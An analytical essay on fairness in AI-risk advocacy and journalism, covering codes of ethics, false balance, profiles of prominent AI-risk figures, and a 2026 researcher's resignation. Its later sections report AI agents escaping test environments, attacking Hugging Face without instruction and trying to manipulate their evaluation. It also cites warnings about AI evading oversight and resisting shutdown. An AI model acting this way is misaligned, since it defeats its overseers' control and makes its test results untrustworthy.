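# Fairness in AI Risk Advocacy and Media Coverage: Profiles, Founders' Money and Who Sets the Agenda

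## What fair advocacy and fair coverage of AI risk would require

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Hardly anyone can assess that possibility alone, so the public relies on scientists, company heads and campaigners who warn of it or dismiss it, and on journalists who choose which of them to quote. Many of these people have money, careers or reputations at stake, so the public has good reason to ask whether they are being fair.

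### The risk and the disagreement about it

The worry is mostly that people could lose control of AI. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, the NPR reporter Kaste described the logical problem of how people who built something smarter than themselves would keep it on their side. Researchers call this the alignment problem, the task of making an AI system's aims match human values. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) drew on more than 100 experts to review the evidence. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, they wrote that humans could lose control if AI systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. They added that experts differ widely on how likely this is.

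Present harms are the damage AI does now, such as discrimination, fraud, misinformation and job loss, and they leave victims and records that researchers can count. The case for catastrophic risk rests on arguments, laboratory tests and early warning signs, because the catastrophes have not happened. The two sometimes overlap. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents (systems that act on their own) had gone online without permission and done things nobody had approved. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the debate's factions, reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The hack was a present harm, and people who fear losing control of AI can also cite it as evidence.

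Experts who disagree about AI risk often state their views as a single number, "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, puts it at effectively zero.

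Experts' estimates of the probability of "doom" are hard to compare because many are undated and because the word means extinction to some experts and permanent disempowerment to others. Sources also report different figures for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives it as about 50%. Readers learn little from either number unless the reporter also gives its date and the question Hinton was answering.

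Part of the disagreement comes from what people imagine AI to be. *The Economics of p(doom)* separates experts who see AI as a controllable tool from those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. People who picture a tool expect failures to be noticed and fixed, while people who picture an agent fear that it will resist being fixed. Familiarity with AI safety ideas also seems to matter. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. The correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right.

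### Who takes part

AI companies do not all fall on one side of the debate over AI risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies kept developing AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later co-founded a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC supports pro-AI politicians and opposes those who want regulation.

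AI safety groups do research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. They include the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar or hour, was an early source of their money and staff.

AI ethics researchers focus on present harms and on the power of AI companies. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, is among the best known. Many of them argue that attention to speculative disasters draws talent and funding away from harms that already fall on marginalised people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the distraction argument. The complaint from the AI safety side is that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard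 to turn into changes to a model.

To measure the divide, Roytburg and Miller also sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But the camps still overlap, since 51% of authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both fields. Some ethics researchers reject the idea of a split altogether. OODA Loop's *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023) reproduces one such objection, that a schism implies an earlier unity that never existed.

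Accelerationists want faster AI development, partly on moral grounds, since they believe AI will save lives and that delay will lead to deaths. They also accuse people who warn of catastrophe of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to an industry's advantage. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* presents the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and his allies as opponents of a "doomsday 'cult'" that they regard as a front for companies trying to crush rivals.

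Other critics fit none of these groups. Populists on the American right, such as Steve Bannon, object to job losses and to the power of technology companies. A group that calls AI a "normal technology" rejects both utopian and dystopian predictions. Funders influence the argument by choosing which research and campaigns to pay for, and the press influences it by choosing which voices reach the public.

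### Framing and agenda-setting

Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, which affects how audiences interpret it. The 22-word statement from 2023 framed AI as a threat to humanity. In a tweet that CJR's *Q&A* (2023) quotes, the linguist Emily Bender framed the same warning as a trick, comparing the signatories to people who shout about a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, including data theft and heavy energy use.

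Labels can also frame the debate. "Doomer" is often an insult, and Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) observed that "AI safety" had come to mean different things to different speakers. Sorting people into factions involves choices too. The Standard divides the field into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle, and puts Amodei with the doomers. Texas Public Radio uses more categories and lists Amodei among people with ties to effective altruism, which invites readers to think about donors as well as the risks of AI.

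Agenda-setting is the influence of media coverage on which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. An issue's salience is its prominence in people's minds compared with other issues. The distraction argument is partly about salience. According to this argument, every headline about extinction leaves the public thinking less about biased hiring software, which could be true even if every headline were accurate.

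### Five tests and where they come from

Two codes supply most of the material for a fairness standard. The Society of Professional Journalists, a US industry organisation, publishes a voluntary code of ethics, and the SPJ (2014) version was in effect for 12 years. Ofcom, the UK's broadcasting regulator, sets mandatory impartiality rules.

| Test | Question | SPJ, 2014 text | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
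| Accuracy | Are claims true and correctly attributed? | Verify information before releasing it; always attribute | Broadcasters must not misrepresent views or facts |
| Proportion | Does the space match the evidence and the stakes? | Provide context; do not oversimplify | Views must receive due weight, which need not mean equal time |
| Disclosure | Do speakers and journalists state their interests? | Identify sources clearly; disclose unavoidable conflicts of interest | Reporters must reveal any personal interest that calls impartiality into question |
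| Range of voices | Who gets a hearing? | Seek out voices that audiences seldom hear | Major controversies need an appropriately wide range of significant views |
| Equal scrutiny | Does the same standard apply to opponents? | Meet the standards you expect of others | Impartiality means not favouring one side |

SPJ's text has little on proportion, so that test rests mainly on Ofcom's idea of due weight. SPJ's line about equal standards concerns journalists' own conduct, but it extends naturally to coverage of rival groups. A newspaper that investigates who funds AI safety groups should look just as hard at who funds their opponents. Disclosure covers any conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could bias a person's statements, whether or not it does. A company head who warns about AI may be sincere, but readers still need to know that the company sells AI.

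SPJ has since revised its code, which members approved in October 2026 with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The August draft dropped the instruction to "give voice to the voiceless" and told journalists to counter the unfair marginalisation of people with less power. Eric Deggans, a member of the drafting committee, explained in Boston 25 News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* that such groups do have a voice, but news outlets too often ignore it. People who live with AI's present harms are already speaking, so the range of voices in AI coverage depends on whom reporters call.

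Neither code binds everyone who now informs the public about AI. Ofcom's rules cover broadcasters, and SPJ cannot enforce its code on anyone. In CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), Liz Kelly Nelson, who runs an organisation for independent journalists, doubted that SPJ's code still matters much to audiences who have left institutional media. But the public still wants accurate reporting, the code's first principle. It drew the largest share of "definitely should" answers in a 2025 survey about what people who provide news should do, reported in Pew Research Center's *The Briefing* (2026).

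### What advocates may do that reporters may not

AI safety campaigners and accelerationists need not make each other's case. A barrister may likewise argue only the client's side, because everyone in court knows the barrister's role and the other side will answer. But a court reporter who printed only that speech would mislead readers, who trust the reporter to choose fairly and cannot see what the article leaves out. A journalist who reported only one side of the AI debate would mislead readers in the same way.

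Both codes allow advocacy if the audience can recognise it. SPJ tells journalists to label advocacy and commentary. Ofcom allows "personal view" programmes, including ones by campaigning members of lobby groups, but the broadcaster must make their nature clear at the start and adequately represent alternative viewpoints in the programme or across a series. These programmes still may not misrepresent facts or views.

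Advocates therefore don't have to present a range of voices, and they may argue that their issue deserves more attention than it gets. But the standards of accuracy, disclosure and equal scrutiny apply to them as much as to anyone, and all the main camps are open to criticism by those standards. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He may argue for that conclusion, but a campaigner who presented it as the settled view of experts would be inaccurate. Prospect quotes a manifesto in which Andreessen accuses people who fear the pace of AI development of wanting "more suffering and death", which they do not want. With the monster comparison, Bender also attributes a motive to the people who signed the extinction statement, and that claim needs separate evidence.

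### Proportion and false balance

Proportion is the hardest test to apply, because a risk can have high stakes but little evidence behind it. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people works out, on average, to 80 million deaths, so by this calculation even a small risk of extinction deserves heavy coverage. John Mecklin, who edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, has said that the magazine covers "the most important things first and most strongly", meaning existential threats. High stakes justify covering a risk, but they don't make the evidence for it any stronger. If the 1% is a guess, so are the 80 million deaths, and a large enough imagined disaster could crowd out any harm that reporters can document.

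False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal. In a familiar case, Snopes (2018) recounts how the BBC was criticised for giving climate deniers a platform without adequately challenging their false claims. BBC executives had already accepted in 2008 that the centre ground of climate science had shifted and that coverage should focus on the consensus. Editors covering AI risk have no similar consensus to rely on. Estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty, so both people who think the danger is well established and people who think it is fantasy will see false balance in equal time for the other side.

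Suppose a radio programme gives five minutes to Yudkowsky and five to LeCun. If the presenter has promised to explain how likely experts think extinction is, the split is false balance. Both guests are at the extremes of expert opinion, and listeners could easily conclude that half of all experts expect near-certain doom, when the average estimate in one 2023 survey of AI researchers was 14.4% over the next 100 years. If the question is whether governments should restrict the most powerful AI systems, the equal split looks much fairer, because that is a live dispute over policy and values and each guest represents a substantial side. The programme would still lack anyone from AI ethics, but Ofcom would let the broadcaster include that perspective in a linked programme.

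Reporters cannot determine the probability of doom, but they can be clear about which question they are asking guests, report the range of estimates instead of one striking number, and explain what each expert means by "doom".

### Timeline

- **September 2014:** SPJ adopts the ethics code that stands for the next 12 years.
- **2015:** OpenAI's backers found the company, partly out of fear that Google would control AI.
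- **2020:** Timnit Gebru leaves Google after a dispute over a paper on the problems of large language models.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signs, but Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) notes that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not.
- **May 2023:** Company heads and researchers sign the 22-word statement on extinction.
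- **September 2025:** NPR (2025) reports on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the movement to slow AI development.
- **September 2026:** The researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigns from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives.
- **October 2026:** SPJ's members approve a revised code.

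## How profiles present the people who warn of AI catastrophe

A profile is a long article or broadcast that presents an issue through one person's life, character and views. Journalists were using the form to write about AI risk well before ChatGPT, because they can't visit the scene of a catastrophe that hasn't happened or interview its survivors, but they can visit the people who fear it and describe their work, habits and pasts. Profiles give readers a way into a difficult subject, though readers may finish with a firm opinion of the person and only a vague idea of the risk.

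Journalists have presented the people who warn of AI catastrophe in very different ways. In The New Yorker, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) profiled the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had become a best-seller. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) covered Musk's warnings for The New York Times, where Metz broke the news in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton was leaving Google. Both Metz articles are closer to news features than to full profiles, but each explains the risk through one man's story. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) introduced Fortune's readers to Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped found Skype. The Times profiled Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2025, and the Indian newspaper DT Next ran a lightly edited version as *DoomsdAI*.

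The longest of these profiles is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 16,000-word investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which The New Yorker published in April 2026. Farrow and Marantz discussed it in a WNYC Studios radio interview, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

### Choosing a subject and getting access

Journalists tend to choose people who already stand out. Aeon noted that Bostrom attracted an unusual amount of press attention for a philosopher, partly because he wrote so much about human extinction. The journalism scholar Declan Fahy, in *The New Celebrity Scientists* (2015), described how coverage of famous scientists mixes their private lives with their ideas until the person comes to represent the ideas. But fame doesn't reliably show who has contributed most. Kahn thought Tallinn had arguably done more about the AI threat than any other technology investor,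 yet opened the article with a quiz-show joke whose answer was Elon Musk.

People with moderate views make weaker subjects for profiles. Khatchadourian found that by 2015 a growing number of AI researchers thought the long-term questions deserved some work but expected neither doom nor utopia. Most of them spent their time on more immediate problems such as privacy, unemployment and weapons. His article is a profile of Bostrom and gives these researchers one paragraph, late in the piece.

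A reporter with close access can hear things that people would not say in a press statement. Khatchadourian was standing nearby at the Royal Society in London when Hinton told Bostrom that governments would use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, Hinton was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

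When the subjects of a profile won't discuss an event, the account of it comes from someone else. In November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, invited Musk to a dinner where Facebook's people tried to talk him out of his fears. Neither man would discuss it in detail with Metz. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI lab, is the source for the line Metz attributes to Musk at the dinner, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous".

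Interviewing the subject may not help a profile writer much. David Remnick, The New Yorker's editor, told WNYC Studios that talking to Altman in 2023 had been "like interviewing a cloud". Farrow and Marantz spoke to Altman more than a dozen times but relied heavily on internal memos and on more than 100 people who knew him.

### Scenes and biography

Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom drinks his lunch from a three-horsepower blender, chews nicotine gum and keeps fourteen lamps in his office. Readers of a profile of Yudkowsky learn that he swapped a golden top hat for a newsboy cap before his book tour. Such details keep people reading, but they have no bearing on AI and make it easier to dismiss the men as cranks.

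Other personal details do matter. Bostrom wears an ankle band with the contact details of a company that will freeze his body when he dies, in the hope that future technology can revive him. He came to AI through transhumanism, a movement whose members hope technology will transform human bodies and minds, and he told the Royal Society audience that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. So he does not oppose technology, and he also has a personal reason to hope that superintelligence is possible, which readers can take into account.

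Yudkowsky's history is just as relevant, because he now wants to shut AI development down but earlier helped one of the leading laboratories get started. He set out to build a human-level AI, and came to believe along the way that making one friendly would be difficult, if not impossible. In 2010 he introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor.

Profiles sometimes describe a personal trait that is relevant to the person's work on AI risk. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* presents Tallinn as methodical in almost everything, which helps explain why he backed 11 organisations with different approaches to AI safety, hoping that one would work.

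Presenting a public issue through individuals may mislead people about what causes it. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that viewers of television reports about individual cases were more likely than viewers of reports about general conditions to hold individuals responsible for problems such as poverty. Iyengar wasn't studying magazine profiles, but readers of a profile of a reckless founder could easily make a similar mistake and overlook the competition that pushes every company to hurry.

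### Telling the argument

Khatchadourian has room to explain Bostrom's argument step by step. An AI with a harmless goal, such as winning a game, would be more likely to succeed if it had more resources and better technology, and if nobody could switch it off. A capable enough system might therefore pursue these "instrumental goals" with as little regard for people as people have for ants. It would not need to be conscious or malicious. Bostrom also worries that learning to control such a system will take longer than building it, and that progress may look slow until the last step.

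Khatchadourian also reports the objections. He describes a meeting of AI researchers in Asilomar, California, most of whom doubted the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability. Nobody knew whether software could rewrite itself so thoroughly without breaking.

Khatchadourian's profile presents one of Bostrom's arguments as a character trait. Bostrom imagines a future with trillions of digital minds and gives it a 1% chance of happening. Even then, he calculates, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would be worth vastly more than a billion present-day lives. Khatchadourian simplifies this to say that Bostrom "believes that his work could dwarf the moral importance of anything else." The calculation would apply to anyone who reduced the risk of extinction, but Khatchadourian's wording makes it sound like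 vanity.

The Yudkowsky profile is much shorter but still conveys the core argument. Yudkowsky uses "orthogonality" to mean that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so AI would not automatically become kinder as it became smarter. The reporter asked whether research into the inner workings of AI models might make them easier to control. Yudkowsky compared this to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had cast doubt on rocks falling off cliffs. The comparison is memorable, but the profile doesn't explain what the research has achieved or why it falls short.

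Metz gives Hinton's fear for humanity about one paragraph. Hinton warns that AI systems often learn unexpected behaviour from their data, and that people are beginning to let these systems run code the systems wrote themselves. Metz doesn't explain how this would lead to catastrophe. The profile covers fake images and job losses first, which at least matches Hinton's account of his immediate concerns.

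Metz treats Musk's argument worst, reducing it to the idea that machines smarter than people could turn against them and referring readers to *The Terminator* and two other films. A much better illustration appears later in the same article. OpenAI had trained a system to win points in a boat-racing game, and it did so while spinning in circles and ramming other boats. The system was pursuing the score its makers had told it to pursue, without any hostility, and they had failed to foresee how it would do so.

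### Who answers, and which interests readers learn about

| Profile | Rough share about the person | Who answers | Interests disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatchadourian on Bostrom | A third | Several AI researchers, by name | A technology millionaire's support for his institute; later, Musk's |
| Metz on Musk | Half | Zuckerberg and AI researchers, by name | Tesla, OpenAI, a brain-implant company and a gift to an AI safety group |
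| Metz on Hinton | Half | "Many other experts", unnamed; Google, on its own conduct | Google's $44 million purchase of his company |
| DT Next on Yudkowsky | More than half | The reporter | His nonprofit and his new book |
| Farrow and Marantz on Altman | Nearly all | Altman and his allies | Altman's investments, his critics' rival companies and the publisher's deal with OpenAI |

The Hinton article is weakest in its range of voices. It reports in a single sentence that many experts, including Hinton's own students and colleagues, consider the threat hypothetical, but it doesn't name them or give their reasons. The Times reporter who profiled Yudkowsky was more open about the disagreement, raising objections in person and estimating the chance of AI catastrophe at 5–10%. But one reporter's estimate, which the article calls "vibes-based", can't show readers where Yudkowsky stands among researchers.

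Named critics are more useful, partly because readers can later check their predictions as well as those of the people who warn of catastrophe. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement was about time scales, and that no responsible person expected anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. Another sceptic, Tomaso Poggio of MIT, predicted in October 2014 that computers would need at least twenty years of basic research to describe the content of images. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for them. Hinton told Bostrom in 2015 that AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070", a forecast he has since abandoned.

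The placement of a disclosure also matters. Khatchadourian quotes Musk's praise for *Superintelligence* near the beginning and mentions Musk's grant to Bostrom's institute near the end, so a reader who stops halfway sees only the endorsement. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recommended the profile to its readers in *From The New Yorker* (Conn, 2015) and disclosed in the first sentence that Bostrom sat on its advisory board.

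Farrow and Marantz disclose in their profile that two of Altman's main accusers, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, went on to found rival AI companies. They also disclose their own part in a class-action lawsuit against Amodei's company, Anthropic.

### Headlines and the prophet

The New Yorker's headline for its article on Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention*, described a technology, but the web page's title, "The Philosopher of Doomsday", describes the man. The Times went further by headlining its profile of Yudkowsky *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (Currier, 2025, reposts the opening under the original headline). The Spectator also called Yudkowsky the "leading prophet of AI doom", and Aeon had described Bostrom as "a doomsday prophet for the empirical set."

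The label "prophet" is partly apt, because both men spent years warning about machines that did not exist, to audiences that mostly ignored them. But it also implies that their claims rest on faith, when anyone can examine a philosopher's argument. A headline writer who uses the word goes some way towards agreeing with critics who already treat the whole subject as a faith. One of them, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, told Khatchadourian that the debate "is really about religion".

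Calling Yudkowsky a prophet also suggests that he makes predictions, which he has become reluctant to do. The Times profile opens with him telling the reporter that there was a 99.5% chance of AI killing him. Much later in the profile, Yudkowsky complains that people trade probabilities of doom the way they once traded astrological signs, and tells them to stop making up the numbers. Readers who remember only the opening will remember the kind of number he now objects to.

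Lawfare repeated the Times's label in an article about Yudkowsky's book, but introduced him through his claim that humanity would fail to invent ways of steering the goals of an AI smarter than the smartest people. Readers could start weighing that claim without first reading about his hats.

### The scientist with regrets

Paraphrasing Hinton, Metz wrote that a part of him "now regrets his life's work". The direct quotation that follows is milder. In it, Hinton consoles himself that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Other outlets repeated the regret at once. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* reported that he partly regretted his advances, and the headline *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* could easily mean that he was sorry to go.

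In a tweet that appears in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google*, Hinton objected that Metz had implied he left to criticise Google, when he had left to talk about the dangers of AI. He also tweeted that Google had acted responsibly. Metz had reported Hinton's wish to speak freely about the risks, and his view that Google had been a "proper steward" until the previous year. But the article also placed him in a "growing chorus of critics" of the companies, so his complaint about emphasis was reasonable.

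Hinton doubted that people could control AI at least eight years before he resigned, so Metz's story of a conversion "from A.I. groundbreaker to doomsayer" is too simple. When Khatchadourian asked him in 2015 whether people could control an AI, Hinton answered that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. His forecast later changed because systems trained on much larger amounts of text impressed him more than he expected. Readers trying to assess the risk can learn more from that reason than from his regret.

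Hinton's standing still made a difference. In March 2018 Etzioni had dismissed the people on Musk's side as philosophers, social scientists and writers rather than AI researchers. This was already an exaggeration, since Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, had supported Bostrom in 2015. It became much harder to maintain after Hinton resigned. Employees who resign in protest, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in 2026, can take on a similar role without having done half a century of research.

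### Musk, the founder who warns and builds

Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and has been building it for much of that time. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". A few weeks after the dinner at Zuckerberg's house that November, he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

The following year Musk helped found OpenAI. According to Fortune (2015), the founders planned to spend up to $1 billion on non-commercial research that they could share widely. Musk's main worry was Google. Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's account, reports that he had urged DeepMind's Demis Hassabis not to sell to Google, arguing that its co-founder Larry Page should not control the future of AI. Page stopped seeing Musk after Musk helped hire Sutskever away from Google. Musk recalled telling Page that nobody would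 need a "countervailing force" if Page hadn't been so cavalier about safety.

At a meeting in January 2017, someone asked Musk how society could live alongside superintelligence, and he recommended a direct connection between brains and machines. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company that aimed to make one. He demanded majority control of OpenAI that September and left early in 2018.

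In March 2023, Elon Musk signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. In July, Hagy (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* that the two men were racing to build a superintelligence that would save humanity from extinction. Two years later, according to Fortune (2025), Musk called the speed of AI progress "a little terrifying" while planning to put xAI's Grok model into a "legion" of Tesla robots. In September 2026, he supported slowing AI development.

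Musk could consistently fear superintelligence, want to be among its builders if somebody is going to build it, and want everyone to slow down together. But the same record fits a competitor whose warnings tend to suit his businesses. In 2023, for example, a pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up with OpenAI. Musk's words can't settle which reading is right. Accepting limits that hurt xAI more than its rivals would be better evidence of his sincerity, but it wouldn't settle whether self-interest discredits a warning.

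Journalists have mostly responded to Musk's warnings by judging Musk himself. Metz headed a section "The Imperfect Messenger" and noted that it was odd for someone so worried about AI to scold reporters for neglecting the lives that self-driving cars could save. That is fair scrutiny of his public record. Dowd (2023), in *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse*, presented his rivalry with Altman as a question of which man was the hero. Readers who accept that question may not ask whether either man should be making decisions about AI.

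Altman has played the same role in a softer manner. Marantz told WNYC Studios that Altman's pleas for regulation made a surprisingly good sales pitch and an even better recruiting pitch. The scientists most able to build advanced AI were among the most frightened of it, so Altman told them he was as scared as they were.

Jaan Tallinn warns of AI catastrophe and also invests in AI companies. Steve Hsu, host of the podcast Manifold, introduced him first as an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, then as someone active in AI safety. The disclosure took a few seconds, and listeners knew about his stake before he started talking.

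### Judging the witness and judging the risk

One argument for profiles is that they reach people who would never open a book of analytic philosophy. Bostrom's book opens with a fable about sparrows who go looking for an owl's egg before they have worked out how to tame an owl. Khatchadourian retells it in a few lines, which explain the control problem to those readers.

Profiles also let readers judge people whose technical claims they can't check. This works best when the person is asking for trust, and the Altman profile is the clearest example. OpenAI's founders had argued that AI was so dangerous that the company needed an unusual structure and a leader of unusual integrity, and by that standard Altman's honesty is a safety question. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the findings by saying that people close to him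 doubted whether he could be trusted with such a technology.

Farrow and Marantz found a long list of alleged deceptions but no single conclusive piece of evidence. Some of the alleged deceptions were trivial, such as a boast about table tennis that Altman says was probably a joke. Others concerned safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment problem. Four people who worked on or closely with that team said it received between 1% and 2%, which OpenAI disputes. Readers can use the reported shortfall to judge the company's next promise, whatever they think of Altman's personality.

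The argument about Altman has continued since the profile. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic, welcomed it as support for what he had been writing for years. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he wrote that the profile made the case against trusting Altman significantly stronger. A month later Altman was in court over his dealings with Musk, and the headline on Fortune's *Sam Altman* page described him as defending himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson".

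Yudkowsky at first resisted the Times reporter because he thinks rational people should care about ideas, not personalities. He gave in partly because the article might win people over. The Altman profile illustrates his concern, since a reader could finish its 16,000 words convinced that Altman is a liar and still have little idea whether anyone can solve the alignment problem. Replacing Altman might not make much difference, either. The profile mentions a report card for "existential safety" on which OpenAI got an F, but no major company did better than a D.

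Sceptics also make the debate about AI risk personal. The Fortune writer who covered OpenAI's founding in 2015 wasn't frightened of intelligent machines, and suggested that studying history instead of computer science at college might be why. Musk answered Zuckerberg's criticism by tweeting that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Neither remark gives readers a reason to think AI is safe or dangerous.

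Russell tells AI researchers a story about how badly a reputation can mislead. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on the atom, dismissed the idea of getting power from it as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He went to Rutherford to discuss the idea, and Rutherford threw him out. A profile of Rutherford that year would have given readers good reason to believe him. But as Khatchadourian points out, science also has a long history of promises that came to nothing, and a profile of an outsider who made one of those promises could have been just as persuasive.

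## How one resignation became a national story in September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. By the following Monday, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower AI development, the heads of rival companies had agreed with him, and President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Far better-known people had given much the same warning before without drawing a similar response.

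### The summer before

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a cybersecurity test. Business Today's *AI safety warning* reports that the agents found ways to communicate outside the test environment and then targeted Hugging Face, a task nobody had given them. They also tried to manipulate the evaluation. OpenAI's developers did not notice the attack as it happened, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, later investigated the attack with OpenAI.

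Within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Meta had an escape too. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. It is evidence that people can lose control of AI agents, but much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, which would take far more capable systems.

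The incidents had changed the debate inside the companies before Coxon resigned. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon signed it, as did Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On 6 September Pachocki published a blog post in favour of a coordinated slowdown. The week before, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

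### From the thread to the White House

Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not understood the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models.

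He also gave an interview to The Wall Street Journal, whose article To Vima reprinted. He said he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its safety work, which he had found earnest. But he said he no longer believed any company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

Some of Coxon's colleagues then publicly agreed with him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Samuel Marks, another team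 leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

On 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the thread's views at over 115 million. A day later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, was more cautious, writing that they had "exceeded 100 million". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports more than 125 million but does not date the count. Well-known accounts helped spread the thread. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* (2026) lists the investor Bill Ackman, who called it worrying, and the broadcaster Krystal Ball among those who responded.

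Coxon appeared on NBC, CNN and Fox News within 24 hours of resigning, according to Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026). CBS News also interviewed him.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

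1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

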